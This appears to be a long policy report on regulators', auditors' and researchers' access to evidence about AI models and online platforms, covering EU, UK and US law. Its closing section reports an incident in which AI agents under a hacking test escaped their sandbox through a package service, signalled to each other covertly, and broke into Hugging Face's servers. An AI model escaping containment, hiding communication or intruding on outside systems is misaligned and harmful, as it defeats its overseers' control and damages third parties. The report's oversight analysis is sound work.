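The Commission has a better argument if it concentrates on models the companies already sell in the EU. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must assess dangers that may stem from development as well as from sale and use. The Commission could treat the escapes as evidence that these assessments, or the security around the models, were inadequate. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply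 that the exemption would mean little if a failed test of an unreleased model brought the test under the Act. OpenAI could add that its breach happened in July, before the Commission had the power to impose fines.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a "general-purpose AI model". If an unreleased model falls outside that definition, the Commission cannot use the article to examine it. It would have to wait for the release or rely on what the developer chose to disclose about tests of the model.

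## Audits and data access for online platforms in the EU and UK

The European Commission has barely begun to use its powers over AI models, but it has supervised the largest online platforms since 2023. These platforms run some of the world's most widely used AI systems, including recommender systems, which predict what each user will watch or click and arrange the feed to match, and moderation systems, which decide which posts to remove. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law that is the longest-running large-scale test of compulsory access, gives regulators, auditors and researchers separate rights to evidence about such systems.

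Regulators increasingly treat feeds as a possible source of harm. In November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its recommendations because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities accept in the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that showing someone particular content may legally count as an automated decision about that person if the consequences are serious.

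The DSA's strictest rules apply to "very large" services, which reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. Their providers must assess and reduce the services' "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or children (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission decides which services belong in this tier. Amazon and Zalando challenged its decisions in court, lost and appealed. Amazon won an order allowing it to delay publishing information about its advertisers, but the EU's Court of Justice soon overturned it.

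### ChatGPT joins the strictest tier

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first AI chatbot in the tier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The tier already included services with built-in AI, such as Google Search, which shows AI-written summaries, and X, which includes the chatbot Grok.

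It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million EU users, cited in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), is for the search function, but ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, because the DSA's risk assessments extend to a service's "related systems". The Commission has not yet decided. If it decides that only search is covered, researchers could study which news sites ChatGPT cites, but perhaps not how it answers a teenager's question about self-harm when it doesn't search the web.

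### Four routes to the evidence

| Route | Who asks | Who decides | What can block access | How the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's demand | The Commission, or the national regulator where the platform has its EU base | The same authority | A successful court challenge | Documents, data, explanations, access to databases, inspections |
| Yearly audit (Article 37) | An auditor the platform hires | The auditor chooses its tests; the platform must cooperate | No general right to refuse, though the platform can redact the published report | Data, premises and answers from staff |
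| Non-public data (Article 40(4)) | A researcher at a research organisation | The national regulator where the platform has its EU base | A failed application; later, missing data or a serious risk to security or confidentiality | A transfer of data, or access inside a secure environment |
| Public data (Article 40(12)) | Researchers, including those at non-profits | The platform, under the Commission's supervision | Failure to meet the conditions on independence, funding, security and need | Usually an API or a searchable library, in real time where possible |

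Regulators have the widest access. They can demand the data they need to check compliance and make a company explain how it designed and tested its algorithms. The Commission can also order access to databases and algorithms and appoint outside experts. It can inspect a company's offices, a power the AI Act does not give it over developers of general-purpose models. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and for access to some of its commercial APIs. Because those APIs have paying customers, X would find them harder to falsify than an interface built for an audit.

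The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaking its main rules, but only up to 1% for giving misleading information or refusing an inspection. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fines are €1.2 billion and €200 million. A company that expects a serious finding could therefore gain by withholding the evidence, although the Commission can add daily penalties until it complies.

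### What the yearly audits found

Each very large service must hire and pay an independent auditor every year, which creates a conflict of interest. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months. Its opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative, and it must explain why if it cannot examine something. If the report is not fully positive, the company has a month to set out what it will do about the recommendations.

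Large accounting and consulting firms such as EY, KPMG and Deloitte have done most of these audits. Their reports are long and legalistic, so the news site Tech Policy Press built a searchable library of them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) used it to compare the latest round. The library cannot yet give a reliable count of how often auditors lacked evidence or declined to give an opinion, because it searches for exact words, can misread tables, and was still missing some 2026 reports at the start of December.

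The clearest negative verdict in their comparison concerns Pornhub, which refused to check the age of all its visitors. Pornhub argued that checks would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, which shows that an auditor can criticise a client and still work for it the following year. The first negative opinion did not change Pornhub's policy. Anyone could see that the site had no site-wide age checks, and Pornhub said so in its own risk assessment, so we cannot tell from this case whether auditors find problems that a company is trying to hide.

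As Scott and Jahangir point out, these documents do not establish whether a platform keeps its users safe, even when the opinion is positive. As an example of a figure that needs more context, they cite TikTok's report that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. It is unclear what share of the AI-generated videos on the platform this represents. TikTok would have labelled about 95% of them if the true total were 80 million, but only about 10% if it were 750 million. An auditor could confirm the 75.7 million figure without learning the total, which someone would have to estimate by examining a random sample of all videos.

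On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to the Commission, the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports, and millions of deceptive ads were seen billions of times in the EU. Its suggested remedies include verifying advertisers, the measure that Meta had tried to avoid in Japan. Meta can still contest the finding. If it stands, annual reports and audits will have failed to end a problem that Meta itself had identified.

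### A request for TikTok data

Researchers can investigate questions that an auditor has not asked. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers obtain non-public data to study systemic risks or a platform's measures against those risks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, sets out the rules. Examples of the data they may request include what individual users saw, how the platform personalised their recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of a feature to different groups. These results are especially valuable because if a platform has randomly given half its users a new feed, researchers can use its records to identify the feed's effects, which outsiders could rarely do by observation alone.

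In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public TikTok posts that they could not reliably get through its API, and for non-public data, including posts users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened.

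The team submitted its application to the Dutch regulator, but TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. The Dutch regulator could therefore give only a non-binding opinion, and the decision fell to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. On 19 February 2026, after about the 80 working days that the rules allow, it rejected the application for failing five of seven criteria. The team had not:

- proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers;
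- said enough about their independence from commercial interests;
- shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential;
- justified the data and the periods requested;
- explained what they could publish without compromising data protection.

The applicants failed the first criterion, although they worked full time at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority making the decision. The regulator could presumably have asked for a translation. The other objections are more substantial, since reported posts may contain personal or illegal material. Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves for treating the application like a request for research funding, when it was a legal procedure that needed the university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. Two of the three applicants had taken part in a pilot for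 the new system. If people with that preparation fail, a small research group without legal support has little chance on a first attempt.

Funding is a further obstacle, according to Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers often need data to win a grant, but applying for data access takes time and legal help that they need a grant to pay for.

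### From approval to data

If the Irish regulator had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request", a formal demand that specifies the data, the deadline and the means of access. The process would then have continued as follows:

1. The regulator publishes a summary of the request on the portal.
2. TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
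3. The regulator decides within 15 days.
4. If TikTok disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator may decline. Otherwise, the two sides have up to 20 working days to begin and up to 40 more to reach an agreement.
5. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands. TikTok has to provide the data by the deadline and tell the regulator within three working days that it has done so.

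If everyone uses all the time allowed, these stages and the initial 80 working days add up to almost eight months. The regulator can also extend its first deadline, and the law firm Matheson notes that a platform may be able to challenge a reasoned request in the Irish courts. A delay of this length is too slow for research during an election campaign, though it may be acceptable for a study of long-term effects on children.

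Under the European Commission's rules, a platform's commercial interests can justify more secure access but do not automatically justify a refusal. The regulator may therefore require researchers to work in a secure environment instead of receiving the data. Either the platform or an outside firm can run this environment, and the operator must keep logs that identify each user and make their activity auditable. An outside operator could keep the platform from seeing these logs, which would reveal the researchers' questions.

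Platforms also have to supply documentation, such as logs of changes to their systems. This could prevent a problem that affected an earlier collaboration between Meta and about two dozen academics. Pierri and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found the research made Meta's platforms look better at limiting misinformation than they normally were. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms because of the 2020 US election, and the published study did not reveal this. Even with accurate data, the academics could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the platforms normally performed.

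In meetings with researchers, some platforms preferred that academics propose hypotheses and the company test them, which would leave the company in control of both the analysis and the data. The delegated regulation gives vetted researchers more independence by forbidding platforms to restrict the researchers' analytical tools.

### How many requests have succeeded

National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission said the applications were being assessed, but not how many of them the regulators had approved, rejected or delayed. Ireland had rejected Goanta and Iamnitchi's application three months earlier.

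Demand had looked much higher in an Irish survey, where 103 researchers planned to make a total of 602 requests in the first year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. At the pace of the first seven months, regulators across the EU would receive about 88. People who answer a survey about data access are probably keener on it than most, and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, called the demand figures indicative in its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Still, such a large shortfall suggests that many researchers are waiting for clearer guidance or have decided that an application is not worth the effort.

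There are few signs of approvals. Matheson described the process as at "a very early stage" and still expected the Irish regulator to start using its power to issue reasoned requests. In September 2026 Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. If so, it is among the first to succeed. Regulators must publish a summary of each request they send to a platform but need not publish the applications they reject, so outsiders will not be able to calculate a success rate from the portal.

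Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services at the time of Mason Hayes & Curran's account, so a staff shortage at the Irish regulator can delay research throughout the EU.

### Enforcing access to public data

The route to public data is simpler because researchers apply directly to the platform, and non-profits that are not research organisations can also use it. But the platform judges the application first, and a rejected researcher has no quick remedy. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) advise researchers to complain to a national regulator or the Commission. The Commission uses complaints to look for systematic breaches but does not rule on individual cases. According to Peers, EU case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court.

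The Commission has taken action against four companies over this duty:

| Company | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| X | Preliminary finding of a breach in July 2024; final decision and fine in December 2025 |
| AliExpress | Accepted binding commitments in June 2025 |
| Meta | Preliminary finding of a breach in October 2025 |
| TikTok | Preliminary finding of a breach in October 2025 |

The decision against X was the first finding of non-compliance under the DSA. The Commission fined X €120 million for misleading blue check marks, an inadequate library of advertisements and restrictions on researchers' access to data. It found that X's terms illegally barred eligible researchers from scraping public posts and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in the United States for breaking its ban on scraping. X has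 challenged the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court.

The cases against Meta and TikTok have moved more slowly. When the Commission listed its enforcement on public data in May 2026, it mentioned no final decision against either company. In December 2026 it accepted commitments from Meta to change how users report posts and appeal against moderation (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*), but these would not give researchers any more data.

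In X's case, 17 months passed between the preliminary finding and the fine. By then, a researcher who needed posts from an election campaign could no longer collect any that users or moderators had deleted. The fine may persuade other platforms to cooperate sooner.

OpenAI will also have to provide public data, but most ChatGPT conversations are private. To study how ChatGPT responds to users, researchers will need to obtain vetted researcher access, collect conversations that users donate, or run their own tests.

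### Ofcom's powers and the UK's plans for researchers

In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom supervises platforms under the Online Safety Act 2023. It can require a company to let it watch remotely, in real time, how an algorithm works or responds to a test that Ofcom specifies. The EU's AI Act is less clear about whether national authorities can query a hiring tool. Ofcom can also interview staff, enter premises and carry out audits.

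British platforms do not have to hire an auditor every year, but Ofcom can order a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert. The company pays the expert, but Ofcom makes or approves the appointment, so the expert has less reason to please the company than an auditor under the DSA does. However, Ofcom must have a specific concern before it orders a report, whereas a yearly audit covers all the main duties even if no one suspects a problem. A company that withholds information from Ofcom risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and its senior managers can face prosecution.

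Researchers in the UK have no equivalent of Article 40 yet. In 2025 Parliament gave ministers the power to create one through regulations, but the details were still under discussion in September 2026, when an expert taskforce published its final report. The taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026). The report's lead author, Boutopoulou (2026), notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X ended free API access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

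Boutopoulou gives a current example of a question that such data could settle. Meta has agreed, subject to a US court's approval, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, and the UK government expects similar protections for British ones. To find out whether these measures work, researchers would need records of how long teenagers used the apps before and after the change, and whether they switched off the limits or opened accounts with a false age. Meta holds most of those records. Surveys could help, but few teenagers remember exactly how long they spent on an app on a given day.

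In 2025, Ofcom set out three options for researcher access: clarifying the existing law, giving platforms new duties, or having an independent intermediary manage access. An intermediary could check researchers' identity and security once and reuse the result for later projects, sparing them much of the paperwork that stopped the Dutch team. If it also held copies of the data, the platforms would not see the researchers' questions, but a single breach could expose the data of users on several platforms.

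## Audit laws for AI developers in the United States

No US federal law gives a regulator powers over AI developers comparable to the European Commission's, but several states have passed laws. Unlike New York City's Local Law 144, which applies to employers that use hiring software, the state laws apply to companies that train the most capable AI models, and they cover only catastrophic risks. They would place no obligations on the vendor in the hiring example, even if its tool rejected large numbers of women.

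### Published frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it requires large developers to publish transparency reports about their models and a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties. Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents to the state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, gives the deadline as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires an independent audit, as the law firm Cooley points out, so the developer reports on its own compliance.

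SB 53 defines a reportable "critical safety incident" narrowly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* later adopted the same definition, which covers:

- theft or alteration of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
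- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or evading its developer's control. New York's law sets the number of people at 100.

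This definition leaves out most early warnings. A developer doesn't have to report that a model's weights were stolen, or that a model escaped its control, unless someone is injured. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 would probably not qualify, unless it had also deceived OpenAI in a way that pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe. A wider definition would produce some trivial reports, but officials can sort through those more easily than they can discover an incident that nobody had to report.

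### Who needs an auditor in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require large AI developers to hire an auditor. SB 315 passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald quotes Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had so far been unwilling. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028.

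The audit requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both thresholds are easy to apply, but each can miss a dangerous developer. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell has no revenue, so it is exempt. The computing threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If a developer learns to get the same abilities from a fifth of the computing, it can match a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations using 8 × 10²⁵ and avoid the audit requirement.

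From 2027, Illinois will require large AI developers to register with its emergency management agency, which will publish a list of them. Each developer must later post its audit report on its website. A registered developer will find a missing report much harder to explain than employers did in New York City, where a missing audit proved little because an employer might not have used a hiring tool at all.

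### What the Illinois auditor can see

The auditor checks the developer's compliance with Section 10 of the law, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit is narrower than Cooley's description of it as covering the whole law. An auditor could still examine how the company handles incidents, because the company's framework has to describe this, but need not check whether the company reported every incident to the state.

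The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid note-taking and copying. The law does not explicitly provide for staff interviews or access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to rerun the developer's safety tests would have to argue that the model counts as "material". It also provides no quick way to settle a dispute over what is necessary.

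The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must disclose the audit staff's conflicts of interest. These rules resemble New York City's and leave the same conflict of interest, since the auditor depends on the developer for work. The EU's rules for platform audits bar firms that have recently sold the company other services, but these rules do not. They also don't require anyone to re-check a sample of the audits.

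The auditor's report must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must explain them as far as it can. The publication requirement prevents the outright withholding that auditors described in New York City.

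But the state also receives only the redacted copy. The law exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit. A simpler rule would give the attorney general the full report from the start.

A developer that skips the audit, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. These are small sums for companies with revenue above $500 million, so breaking the law could be profitable even if the state were certain to find out. The penalty section does not list refusing to give documents to an auditor, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without them is not the audit the law requires.

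### Following a framework and being safe

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing each new model for help with biological weapons, and to withholding any model that scores above 80. A model scores 74, a senior manager signs the form and the company releases it. The auditor reads the records and correctly reports that the company followed its framework. The model could still be dangerous if the test failed to reveal what it can do, or if the limit should have been 60. A developer could also fail the audit because someone skipped the test on a harmless model.

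SB 315 requires this compliance audit. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law lets the developer decide what those assessors test and how deeply.

Compliance checks are useful because a company under pressure to release a model may quietly drop a safeguard it has promised. But the law sets no minimum level of safety for a framework and punishes developers for breaking their own, which gives them a reason to promise less. A company that misses one of the monthly tests it promised is in breach, even though it would have complied by promising and running one test a year. Developers must publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see a promise being weakened.

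### Standards and registration for auditors

California and Virginia have started by passing laws about auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026, reports that California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Virginia's HB 797 all became law that year. The group campaigns for such laws and testified in favour of auditing at hearings on the California bills, but it had little reason to misreport whether the three bills passed.

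| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency convenes working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | The state creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered people and firms from offering or conducting AI audits |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission studies how the state could license auditors and recommends a bill |

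SB 813 began with a more controversial model, promoted by the non-profit Fathom and described in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), in which companies that voluntarily pass an outside assessment gain some legal immunity if their products cause harm. That could persuade developers to accept audits without a mandate, but it would also give them a much stronger reason to prefer a lenient assessor. In June 2026 the sponsors of SB 813 and AB 1405 amended the two bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

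Registration lets the public see who the auditors are and lets the state exclude bad ones. It does not ensure that auditors are competent unless the state sets a standard for entry. It could also do harm if California applied its ban not just to firms that sell audits but also to academics and journalists who test AI products without the company's permission.

Virginia is at an earlier stage, and the Transparency Coalition expects its legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. Illinois will require audits from 2028 under "generally accepted auditing standards". AI safety auditors have no equivalent of the detailed rulebook that financial auditors use under that name. If California's working groups finish their standards in time, auditors may well use them for the Illinois audits.

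### The federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier every six months to audit their compliance and judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a separate bill that followed in July, separates the compliance audit from the safeguards review. It would require the largest developers to undergo both and the next tier to undergo only the compliance audit.

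| | Illinois SB 315 | June draft | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
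| Frequency | Yearly | Every six months | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems |
| First to receive the report | The developer | The federal director who licenses verifiers | The developer | The responsible federal official and the developer, at the same time |

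The federal texts fix several weaknesses in the Illinois law. Their access rules cover staff and systems as well as documents, and a licensed verifier must state in its report any material limit on what it could examine. Under the June draft, the government could order a further audit to reproduce a verifier's findings, like the re-checks in Gujarat. If new information showed that an earlier clean finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to tell the government, which matters for models that change between audits. Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so going 90 days without a verifier could cost up to $90 million.

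The FRONTIER Act also widens the definition of a reportable incident. It removes the requirement that someone be hurt, both for theft of model weights and for loss of control, so the Hugging Face hack would be much more likely to qualify.

Deciding whether safeguards are adequate is the hard part. Under both texts, they are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $10 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. A more lucrative model could pass with a higher risk. No verifier can currently tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance for a kind of disaster that has never happened, and the developer will usually estimate the benefits.

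The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers some reason to be strict, because a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Verifiers would still depend on developers for their fees. The June draft would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few firms would risk liability for a billion-dollar disaster without such protection, but the protection would leave the threat of losing a licence as the main check on careless work.

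The bills also differ from the state laws in how they handle the computing threshold. The FRONTIER Act directs officials to consider more efficient training methods when they review the threshold, but allows them only to raise it. If dangerous models come to need less computing, officials would need the power to lower the threshold.

### Could Congress override the states?

The June draft would stop states from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. It would not affect generally applicable laws or laws on how people deploy and use AI, so Local Law 144 would probably remain enforceable. The Illinois audit is harder to classify, because a framework covers both a model's development and its release. The override and the federal audits would both lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

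A federal override of state AI laws has opponents on different sides. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling it a "non-starter". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules.

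The White House tried to act without Congress in December 2025 by issuing an executive order against state AI regulation. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but the federal government can challenge state laws in court.

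Congress has not passed either bill. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor. One of them would require outside audits of advanced AI developers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel still debating a federal override of state AI laws in early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard closer.

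If a future federal law requires equivalent or stricter incident reports and audits, Illinois can let developers comply with that law instead of its own. This would avoid duplicate work without federal law overriding state law. The option applies only to federal rules, so an audit done for another state would not automatically count.

### The dispute over compulsory audits

Supporters of audit laws want verification instead of trust, and they cite other industries that already have it. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* compares AI with medicines, which companies must test in clinical trials under a regulator's rules. The comparison supports outside scrutiny but not necessarily outside auditors, since drug companies run many of their own trials and the regulator reviews the results.

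The Transparency Coalition prefers the example of accounting, where a firm's reputation depends on honest work. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the fraudulent energy company Enron. The collapse may have frightened other auditors, but concern for its reputation had not stopped Andersen from approving those accounts.

The most serious objection is that auditors do not yet have reliable methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know. It also finds little agreement on the key risks. This is a strong argument against asking a verifier to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one against the Illinois audit, because an accountant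 can check whether a company ran a test it had promised without knowing whether the test was any good.

For audits under these laws, the shortage of experts is a bigger problem than cost. Even a $5 million audit would cost only 1% of revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold, and 0.1% for one with $5 billion in revenue. But the more time the few available experts spend checking paperwork, the less they have for testing models.

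Lawyers disagree about how much the state rules conflict. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The second view looks more accurate so far, because a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the deadline in all three states. The burden on developers would grow if several states each required a separate audit by an auditor licensed by that state.

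Companies also worry that an honest report could harm them. Cooley warns that audits may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some documents confidential. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one. A trial could help a company fix problems early, but it could also show the company which auditor is most lenient.

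The Center for Democracy and Technology counts industry leaders among those calling for independent assessments, but a company can favour these in principle and still oppose a particular audit law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it committed itself to supporting disclosure, not compulsory audits.

A clean report could also enable audit-washing, because many customers would assume that someone had tested the model. Illinois could reduce this risk by requiring the published summary to state whether the auditor tested any model and which safety claims they accepted without checking.

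## Access granted by agreement: embedded evaluators and government testing

Illinois will first require audits in 2028, and the European Commission has not yet reported compelling an evaluation of any model. For now, outsiders examine the leading developers' unreleased models and internal records mostly with the developers' agreement. The agreement determines what the evaluator can see, who chooses the questions, who pays, who can redact or block the report, and who can end the access.

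In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. That summer, models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems. One of these incidents, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, led to an outside investigation on much narrower terms.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

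In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran AI agents in sandboxes (isolated computer environments) and switched off some safeguards to reveal the agents' full abilities. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents escaped through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages.

Warning signs had been appearing for two months. In May, agents working on other tasks began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July staff took Artifactory offline after discovering that agents had gained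 administrator control of it. OpenAI tightened its controls and resumed the tests on 7 July.

A day later, agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names. They used another flaw to reach the internet, found publicly exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and got into the company's systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

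Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. An auditor who relied on OpenAI's incident reports would have found nothing about the intrusion that week, even if those reports were completely honest.

### Three researchers and seven questions

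According to Goyal, Cen and Ho, three outside researchers investigated seven agreed questions over six days, without querying the main model and subject to company redactions. Two were staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the third was a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group. The investigators' report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), confirms this account but adds that OpenAI widened their access during the investigation.

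On 29 July OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair because some of the test's tasks had turned out to be impossible, but it also gave OpenAI a chance to shift some of the blame from its model to the test.

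OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July, when nearly all the records METR reviewed were made. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

The first visit lasted two days. The investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so the set could easily have missed agents that had only used the message board. After METR pointed out limitations in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

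To check its transcripts for gaps, METR drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in the transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Checking one record against the other was sensible, although both came from OpenAI.

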